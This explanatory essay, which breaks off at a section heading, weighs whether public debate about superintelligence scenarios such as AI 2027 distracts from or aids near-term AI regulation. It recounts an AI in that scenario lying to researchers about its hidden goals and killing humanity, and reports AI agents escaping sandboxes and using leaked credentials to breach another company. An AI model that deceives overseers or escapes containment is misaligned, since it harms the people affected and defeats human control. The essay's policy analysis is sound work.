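# Does public argument about AI futures help or hinder near-term AI regulation?

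## AI scenarios and the rules a government can adopt now

Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and campaign groups have argued in public about what would happen if someone built AI more capable than any human. Governments have meanwhile had to decide how to regulate the AI that people already use. The same ministers, legislators, journalists and voters follow both discussions, and people disagree about how one affects the other. Critics say that talk of AI futures leaves less attention for rules a government could pass this year, or leads it to pass bad ones. Defenders reply that nobody can write sensible rules for a fast-changing technology without some idea of where it is heading, and that a detailed scenario is easier to argue with than a vague one.

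Governments that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England started the series of scientific reviews that includes *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report says lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Until the data arrive, lawmakers have to rely on someone's account of the future, even if it is only the unspoken assumption that next year will look like this one.

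### The terms of the dispute

Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. No such system exists, so the clearest examples are fictional. One is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI company reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, and AI research then runs about 2,000 times as fast as it would without AI help. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a less capable system, one that matches people across most intellectual work.

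Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the idea its standard form, defined it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) to include both the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, such as a dictatorship that superintelligent AI had made impossible to remove.

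Bostrom also made a calculation that still influences the dispute. If the Earth can support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives, cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point saves, on average, 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. By that arithmetic, hardly any present harm matters as much. In a position paper criticising this way of thinking, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch says it gives the odds of extinction more weight than improvements such as building a hospital. The recent warnings about AI do not depend on the calculation, though. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone now alive within ten years has reason enough to worry without counting future generations.

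Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes, job loss and harm to children who use chatbots. Thin evidence is a problem for these harms too. For example, criminals use AI-generated material for scams, blackmail and intimate images of people who never agreed to them. Bengio and colleagues found ample documentation that these crimes happen but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

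A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that by mid-2025 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. They gave 70% as the score for a typical skilled non-expert. Anyone can check the forecast against the actual score.

A scenario is a step-by-step account of one way events could unfold, which may or may not be offered as a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered theirs as a forecast, with "predictive accuracy" as their goal. The British government's science office, GO-Science, instead designed the scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) for testing policies. Its analysts took six factors that they judged both influential and highly uncertain, and combined them in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. They left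 new policies out of all five so that officials could test a policy against each without having to predict which one will happen. This method is called scenario planning. Unlike a forecast, the exercise may still have been useful if 2030 resembles none of the five futures.

A near-term measure is a law, rule or enforcement action that a government could adopt now with existing institutions. One example is a requirement that AI companies report serious accidents to a regulator.

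### The story in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Its authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, the founder of a policy group; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They made the scenario detailed partly so that others could later judge who had been right.

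The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company a few months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because each improvement then speeds up the next. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. In 2027 its systems take over the coding and then the research itself, while the human researchers mostly watch. China, short of advanced chips, concentrates its AI work in one vast data centre and steals OpenBrain's model, and the US government becomes more involved in response. Meanwhile OpenBrain's AI has acquired long-term goals that nobody intended. Researchers discover that it has been lying to them about work that could have exposed those goals, the news leaks, and a small group of executives and officials must decide whether to carry on. In the "race" ending they carry on, because China is only months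 behind. The AI spreads through the government and the military, directs a rapid build-up of robots, and then kills all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the US merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can monitor, so that they catch bad goals as they form. Superintelligence still arrives, but it answers to a committee of company leaders and officials, who use their power in a way that is largely good for the world.

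The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario AI 2027, said it was not recommending any policy, but one part of the scenario bears on rules that a parliament could pass now. The group expects public knowledge of AI to lag months behind the systems companies have internally, and the gap to widen once AI does the research. A few people would then make the decisive choices with little oversight. A lawmaker could share that concern and act on it while rejecting nearly everything else in the scenario.

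### The public argument from 2023 to 2026

The argument reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement's signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

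Neither text described how the danger would unfold, but Aschenbrenner (2024) did in *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on safety at OpenAI, and Axios (2024) noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that by June 2024 he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. His 165-page essay extrapolates from trends. The computing power that goes into leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and more efficient algorithms were adding about another half, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. From these trends he projected AGI by 2027, which he called "strikingly plausible", and superintelligence by the end of the decade, with a US government project along the way. He also thought that the free world had to stay ahead of China. *AI 2027*, published ten months later, shares many of the same elements, including automated research, Chinese espionage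 and a government drawn in late, but in its story the race itself leads to disaster.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a second, shorter appeal, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included Nobel laureates, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario intended mainly to recommend a US-China deal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

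On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time senior colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with him, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

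### What a government could do now

The near-term measures under discussion fall mostly into five kinds.

- Transparency duties oblige an AI company to publish its safety plans and test results, or to file them with a regulator. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, Bengio and colleagues report. Most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.
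- Incident reporting obliges a company to tell an authority, usually within a set time, when its system causes serious harm or comes close to it.
- Liability rules settle who pays when AI does damage. They can work without a specialist regulator, since the injured person goes to court and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care.
- Child-safety rules for chatbots can require age checks, reminders that the user is talking to a machine, or a fixed procedure for when a child writes about suicide.
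- Enforcement of existing law needs no new statute. A consumer-protection agency can pursue a company that misleads customers about its chatbot, and an equality body can pursue an employer whose hiring software turns women away.

People who fear extinction ask for many of the same things. Besides the pause, the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted audits, liability for harm that AI causes, new regulators, and watermarks on synthetic material. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people already feel. Joe Benton, a former Anthropic safety manager who spoke out days after Coxon, called for more transparency and independent safeguards, according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026). These requests may have been overlooked, since a six-month halt and the word "extinction"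 make better headlines than an auditing requirement.

Only some rules address both current harms and the dangers described in AI scenarios. A duty to report incidents is useful whether the incident is a fraud or an AI system that its operators cannot stop, but age checks on a chatbot do nothing about superintelligence. Governments cannot yet adopt the deal in *AI 2040*, because it needs a treaty and a system for verifying it, and neither exists. A legislature could pass a national ban on superintelligence now, but somebody would then have to define what the ban covers and find a way to detect violations.

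### Three complaints

Critics of AI scenarios tend to raise several objections together. At least three are worth considering separately, because a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

One objection to public argument about AI futures is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that in September 2026 safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI, as they had about once a year since the pause letter. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) criticizes *AI 2027*, treats existential-risk narratives as an ideological distraction, and argues for turning governance back to job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of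 the hypothesis. People who read about extinction might care less about fraud, or institutions might move their agendas, money and expertise, whatever individuals feel.

Institutional distraction is hard to recognise. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition covered. A critic could call this distraction, but Bengio and colleagues explain it as a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations panel.

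Those who complain about wrong rules start from nearly the opposite premise, that scenarios do move governments, but in a bad direction. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts. One, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns of extinction. Another is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development unrestricted. The third is a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that each camp's story narrows the range of policies that look possible. Those who fear extinction push for centralised control, Andreessen's side rejects regulation, and some scholars of present harms come close to thinking reform futile. The comparison covers only one text per camp, so it can show how the arguments work but not what any government did in response.

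Other versions of this complaint are more pointed. VandeHei and Allen report the suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to invite regulation that would suit them as the dominant firms. The two reporters, however, found people inside the companies increasingly frightened. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical review of the newer scenario, argues that the plan would fail by its authors' own standards and that attempting it would destroy things the reviewer values.

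The third complaint is that a story with a year in its title can turn out conspicuously wrong and lose credibility, and lawmakers may then discount the authors' sensible proposals along with their dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 to prevent a misreading. They explained that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI at publication, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The two can easily differ, though few people who see only the title will work that out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and the remaining 45% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2029.

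The complaints also partly conflict. If scenarios persuade legislators to pass bad laws, that fits poorly with the idea that scenarios keep them from regulating. If missed dates discredit a scenario, it becomes less likely to distract anyone. Later sections test each complaint with different evidence. They use surveys and experiments to see whether fear of extinction displaces other worries, the texts and outcomes of bills to see what lawmakers did with the warnings, and the record of events to see whether forecasts came true on time.

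## The case that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from regulation

Proponents of the distraction hypothesis usually argue that legislators, reporters and voters can attend to only so many problems at once, and that extinction takes up much of their attention because nothing else sounds as serious. In their view, talk of extinction also makes companies seem less responsible, because people wonder what a future machine might do and forget to ask what a company did last year. Ordinary rules also seem pointless to people who think the machine is inevitable. Meanwhile, companies go on selling AI under weak rules, and some critics think they encourage the talk of doom for that reason.

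Nearly all of these claims are factual and could, in principle, be checked. A researcher could count the hearings on each subject, or find out whether the companies that warn of extinction also lobby against labour rules. But counting hearings can't settle how much of a parliament's time a small chance of extinction deserves compared with a great deal of wage theft, which is a judgement about priorities. People on both sides often move between factual claims and judgements about priorities without saying so.

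### How the argument developed

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price replied, and his *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editorial's main charges. *Nature*'s editors called the warnings "a magician's sleight of hand". They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The claims about attention and profit therefore appeared together from early on.

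In February 2024, Scientific American printed *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender. The neglected harms they listed were wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that makes wage theft routine. They also objected that the voluntary promises AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 were toothless and hinted at an apocalypse instead of addressing harms people already suffered.

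The same month, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, warned that ministers had drifted towards a narrow view of AI safety. It said exaggerated fears of an apocalypse should not distract them from nearer problems such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the use of copyrighted work to train AI. The committee still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, so it was asking ministers to rebalance their work on AI safety, not abandon it.

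James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, made the fullest version of this argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*. He called the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic revived the argument in September 2026. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning *American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote that Coxon had set off a mass panic, and that this was the worst possible setting for making policy. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) described the chief executives' warnings as a "misdirection play".

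The mildest critic is Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. He told the reporter Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse. But he complains that once the panic is about everyone dying, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

### Whether extinction crowds out other subjects

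O'Sullivan offers the most specific evidence that talk of superintelligence has influenced governments. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but it placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, to work on extreme risks. Even the EU's AI Act, which tries to regulate present harms, has a section on possible risks from future general-purpose models.

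These examples show where some of the political effort went, but not that other rules lost out as a result. To show that, O'Sullivan would need some reason to think that a law on warehouse surveillance, say, would have advanced if nobody had mentioned extinction, and he does not attempt that comparison. His description of the British institute is also disputable, because Oldenburg and Papyshev found bias, misuse and "societal resilience" on its agenda alongside catastrophic risks.

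Three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), expect the opposite effect. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that fear of catastrophe brings political momentum and money to AI regulation in general, and wins support from people who would not normally care about privacy or discrimination. Rules against present harms also give lawmakers statutes to extend to catastrophic risks, which is easier than writing new ones. Some tools address both kinds of risk. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, can reveal abusive output as well as dangerous knowledge or strange behavior in new situations.

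Tokson and colleagues see "little reason to think" that work on one kind of risk will impede work on another, but this is a prediction about politics, and they have no more data than O'Sullivan does. The prediction is most plausible for duties that fall on the developer of a model. In one of O'Sullivan's examples, a handheld device plans an Amazon warehouse worker's route and monitors her bathroom breaks. Red teaming does not help her, so a legislature that wants to do so has to pass a different law, which takes time it could spend on other work.

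The events of September 2026 give the crowding-out claim only mixed support. At a meeting Barrett attended in suburban New Jersey, his neighbours asked their member of Congress about the resources that data centres consume and also about self-improving machines taking over the world. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that critics were using Coxon's warning to attack Congress for doing so little to regulate AI. One anecdote and one news story cannot settle the question, but the neighbours' worry about a machine takeover did not keep them from asking about data centres, and the critics treated the warning as a reason to regulate.

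Alarm about extinction comes in bursts, about once a year by Sinha's count, and most warnings never produce one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread when so many others did not. Bills take months or years to pass, so a two-week burst might do no harm to a bill on hiring software, or it might use up the only two weeks that year when legislators wanted to hear about AI. Experiments on individual readers, such as those by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, cannot show which of these happens.

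### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Price's reply to *Nature* about priority is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His slogan for this principle is "Big bang, low bar", which he hopes will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price uses commercial aviation as a safer standard. It has roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, so the risk is around one in ten million per flight.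 He suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk over the next decade, above 10%, is about a million times higher.

One objection is that a low enough bar would let anyone block any project by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but thinks it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities that AI researchers give are far from tiny. He also points out that mistakes on the two sides are not equally serious. Wrongly dismissing the danger could kill everyone, so he puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss it. He argues that *Nature*'s editors had not assembled the expertise they would have needed to meet that burden.

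This is a good answer to anyone who calls the warnings fearmongering, but not to Mollick, who already takes the danger seriously and thinks it gets too much attention. A threshold for taking a risk seriously does not determine how many hours a committee should spend on it. Price himself wants people to work on short-term and long-term risks together, and calls the polarisation between the two camps an unnecessary distraction.

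Some critics avoid the question of probability by treating the danger as imaginary. Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, unable to reason, and called machines going rogue a "fantasy". That position became much harder to hold in July 2026, when swarms of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company's systems. Barrett, who distrusts the chief executives as much as anyone, thinks the public mood afterwards was understandable. Nobody died, and the incident was nowhere near an extinction. But AI agents that escape their operators' control have now done damage, so a rule on how companies contain them would address a present harm.

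### Who gets the blame

O'Sullivan argues that when people discuss whether a future machine will turn on humanity, they stop discussing whether companies are accountable for what they sell. Questions about layoffs and biased software become puzzles about consciousness and control. He also dislikes the word "alignment", the usual term for making AI systems do what people want, because it makes the central problem, which he thinks is political, sound technical. Researchers then seem like the right people to solve it, and many of them work for the companies.

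Sinha finds the same shift in everyday vocabulary. When a chatbot invents a court case, companies and newspapers say that it hallucinated. The word implies a mind that normally perceives the truth and has suffered a lapse. In Sinha's account, the program predicts plausible text whether it is right or wrong, so "hallucination" makes an ongoing weakness of the product sound like an accident.

In Sinha's view, coverage of the July hack had the same fault. Reports described "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts" (a sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running software). A plainer account would be that agents in a test run got past internal barriers and used leaked credentials to reach another firm's servers. That account prompts questions about the people involved, such as who set up the test and who was supposed to be watching. But the incident is no less alarming when described plainly,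 and someone who fears losing control of AI could adopt Sinha's vocabulary and keep the same conclusions.

Barrett criticizes executives who talk as if they were bystanders. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea. Barrett responded that Amodei should slow down his own company. He argues that a demand for national or global rules sounds responsible but hides the fact that the big companies could tighten their own testing immediately.

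The standard defence is that a company that slows down alone just gives the lead to a less careful rival. O'Sullivan sees this defence as part of the problem, because every company can point to a worse competitor and so none ever has to stop. But such a race is also a standard reason for a law that binds all the competitors at once. Barrett agrees that a law is needed. He wants companies to act first and Congress to write whatever works into law, but he thinks voluntary restraint is so unlikely that Congress should start now.

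### Whether the future looks fixed

O'Sullivan calls the next step in his argument "the manufacture of inevitability". Since the mid-20th century, he writes, people have predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the predicted date has kept moving later. A horizon of five to 20 years is close enough to justify huge investments and far enough away to put off accountability. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean that nobody can stop them. Investors and young researchers then choose the approach that seems to be the future, and other ways of building AI lose money and talent.

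The description fits people who want to win a race. According to Sinha, Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. The description fits campaigners poorly. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause and for a ban, which it would not have done if it believed the technology was unstoppable. The best-known scenarios are not set in the distant future either. *AI 2027* put a year in its title, so readers could check its predictions soon after it was published.

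Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for a sense of inevitability in the manifesto-style texts that section 1 introduced, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They put the same four groups of questions to each text:

- What does the future look like, and is AI a threat or a solution?
- Who wins and who loses, and which values matter?
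- Does AI continue earlier technological progress or break with it?
- Is the outcome fixed, or can people change it?

They concluded that all three texts present the future as largely settled unless people adopt the proposed remedy. MIRI expects extinction unless there is an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Andreessen expects prosperity as long as governments leave markets alone. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless communities and workers take power over how researchers build it, and considers refusing to build something a legitimate choice. Since Hanna is DAIR's research director, the finding applies to both sides of the distraction dispute, and on this reading the people who complain that extinction stories narrow the debate also tell a story that narrows it.

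The word "deterministic" may be too strong for what Oldenburg and Papyshev found. A lookout who warns that the ship will hit a rock unless someone turns the wheel is making a prediction, but also assumes that someone can turn it. All three texts are conditional warnings or promises of this kind.

The choice of texts also limits the findings. Oldenburg and Papyshev picked prominent authors, which makes sense for a close reading, but a single document, such as the one by the investor Andreessen, cannot show how common its views are in the camp it represents. In the chosen texts, DAIR describes how it does research, while MIRI argues for an international policy, so some of the differences between them may reflect the type of document rather than the camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and they suggest interviews as a next step.

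### Who gains

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes and rejects several suspicions about why AI companies talk about extinction. They might be advertising, since an AI dangerous enough to kill everyone would also seem capable enough to be useful to customers. They might want to keep plagiarism and water use out of the news. Or they might be seeking regulatory capture, through rules so strict that only a few large, well-connected firms could satisfy them. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is defending his own side, but his evidence is easy to check.

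He first points to worried people who have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but only a very large bias could produce a majority if few researchers were worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

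Alexander then cites the executives' past as evidence against the claim that their warnings are a sales technique. Amodei was voicing such concerns years before he had a product to sell. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry, he was debating with other AI safety enthusiasts how to prevent a superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he was worrying publicly about how to get rival developers to cooperate on safety.

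All this makes it very unlikely that companies invented the fear, but it matters less to the claim that they benefit from it. Alexander's evidence does count against O'Sullivan's description of the shift of attention as deliberate, but much of O'Sullivan's argument would hold even if every executive were sincere. A company that says it is building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook its losses, and a safety team that publishes papers on extinction makes routine regulation look trivial. O'Sullivan's best example of money prevailing is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. The episode suggests that a company will put its business ahead of its stated mission when the two conflict,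 but it is little evidence of whether talk of extinction delays laws.

Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow down gave the suspicion a more concrete basis, because it required permission for rivals to coordinate, which competition law normally forbids. A few days later, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, said at a Georgetown University event that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and exemptions from competition law at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,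 called the request a "ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks between the companies.

An exemption could protect the companies that hold it, whatever their motives for requesting it. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to refuse it or attach strict conditions, and they don't need to decide whether Amodei is sincere.

The critics also disagree about the motive. *Nature*'s editors thought that talk of doom attracts investment. Wimbish and Dayen suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown because they are spending their money so quickly. Barrett thinks the executives hope to forestall government oversight, whereas Ferguson is wary of firms that ask Washington for more of it. Different companies could have different motives in different years, but a theory that accepts any motive that fits recent events is hard to refute, and so it is hard to learn much from it.

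### What the critics want instead

Critics who say attention has gone to the wrong place should be able to say where it ought to have gone, and their answers vary widely. Some name harms but no law to address them. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, makes a proposal that few others mention, to revive the in-house technology office that Congress lost in 1995, when Newt Gingrich led the House of Representatives.

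| Critic | What lawmakers neglect | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Bender, in Scientific American | Wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfakes, discrimination, wage theft | Base policy on independent research into actual harms |
| O’Sullivan | Automated management, content moderators' trauma, surveillance, bias, energy use, damage to democracy and mental health | Regulate automated management, support moderators, limit surveillance, audit for bias, constrain energy use |
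| Oldenburg and Papyshev | People whom AI has already harmed, few of whom receive compensation | Catalogue incidents, create complaint and redress procedures, test policies in pilots |
| Barrett | Cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud | Stricter testing by companies, which Congress then makes law |
| Wimbish and Dayen | Powers that the government already has | Enforce existing laws |
| Moran | Congress's lack of technical advice | Rebuild its technology office |
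| Sinha | Misleading language about machine minds | Drop the metaphors and reassess AI as a set of computational tools |
| Mollick, in Mills | Jobs, schools, health care | Encourage employers to use AI to help workers and not to replace them |

The distraction hypothesis is easiest to test where a critic names a measure that a legislature could have passed, because talk of extinction cannot have displaced a bill that nobody had drafted. Bias audits and limits on workplace surveillance are specific enough to track through a parliament, but "protect democracy" is too vague, and Mollick's hopes for AI tutoring and better health care depend only partly on regulation.

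Some of the critics' demands also overlap with those of people who fear extinction from AI. O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they release a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction would support both proposals. Barrett wants small regulatory steps now partly to prepare for "drastic pull-the-plug options", should anyone ever need them.

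### Using the laws that exist

Wimbish and Dayen's advice to use existing laws and not panic is older than the events of September 2026. In 2023 two former FTC officials at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that the agency could already act against AI companies under its powers over competition and consumer harm. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, agreed. She said there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", meaning the laws against unfair competition, collusion, discrimination and deception (Washington Times, 2023).

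After Coxon's resignation, Khan returned to the theme in an opinion article that urged the government to use the many laws it already has against the AI giants (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*). One of her precedents is relevant to the fear of a race between AI companies. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) describes it as a 1934 Supreme Court decision that outlawed a "race to the bottom". The ruling that fits this description is *FTC v. Keppel*, about a sweet manufacturer that used a lottery to sell to children. Honest competitors had to copy the lottery or lose customers, and the Court let the FTC treat that pressure as unfair competition. If the reasoning extends to AI, a regulator could act against a company whose recklessness forces its rivals to cut corners on safety, without a new law or an exemption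 for the companies.

The main appeal of this approach is speed. It also reduces the supposed competition for attention, because an agency can open a case while Congress argues about superintelligence. A later section covers actual cases, along with the record of legislation and enforcement, but the argument has weaknesses that do not depend on how those cases turned out.

People who want no regulation at all also start from the premise that existing laws apply to AI. NetChoice (2023), a trade association for internet companies, listed the agencies and laws that already cover biased hiring, deceptive marketing and deepfakes, and concluded that the country "does not need bigger government". Senator Ted Cruz cited the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Credit Reporting Act in support of a pause before any new regulation. He also called the FTC's investigation of OpenAI "a clear abuse of authority".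 People can therefore agree that existing laws apply but disagree completely about whether anyone should enforce them against an AI company. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, found the principle popular with officials, advocates, academics and companies, but its practical meaning "murky".

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. Ferguson told lawmakers in April 2026 that the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and fraud that AI makes easier, but that it should not become an overarching regulator of the technology (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Most of the laws on the critics' list are enforced after the harm is done. A victim of discrimination can sue and an agency can fine a company that lied, but these remedies would be no use after an extinction. A general ban on deception also does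 not require a company to publish its test results or report an accident.

Khan does not think existing laws are enough. On 4 October 2026 she dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She called big technology firms' record of self-regulation "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have Congress confirm that existing consumer-protection law covers AI and, in the same effort, protect the public from catastrophic harms.

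## The case that scenarios make risks and policies concrete

It is easy to picture Lina Khan's enforcers using existing law against a company that lied to its customers, but harder to say what that law, or any new one, would accomplish if an AI company had handed its research over to its own AI systems. Defenders of scenarios see this difficulty as the reason to write them, because a proposal can sound sensible until someone describes the situation in which a government would have to rely on it.

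### Why the AI Futures Project writes stories

An author who writes a dated sequence of events has to make specific claims, which can turn out to be wrong. If a company automates its research in March, the author has to decide what its rival does in April, and readers can dispute either step. A general warning such as "AI could go badly wrong" is too vague for any event to disprove or for a legislator to turn into a rule. When the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, it said it had wanted to work things out step by step and avoid "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia".

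Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, makes the same demand of optimists. In August 2026 he told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that people who expect society to muddle through should describe what that would look like. He suspects the description would resemble *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo takes his inspiration from military planners. In his account, Japanese officers played out their plan for the 1942 Battle of Midway beforehand, and in one game the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north, which wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know they were coming, but the Americans did know and were waiting. Kokotajlo tells the story to argue for testing plans this way. It supports his argument, but the officers had found the flaw and sailed anyway, and a government could likewise ignore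 a problem that a scenario reveals.

### How scenario scrutiny works

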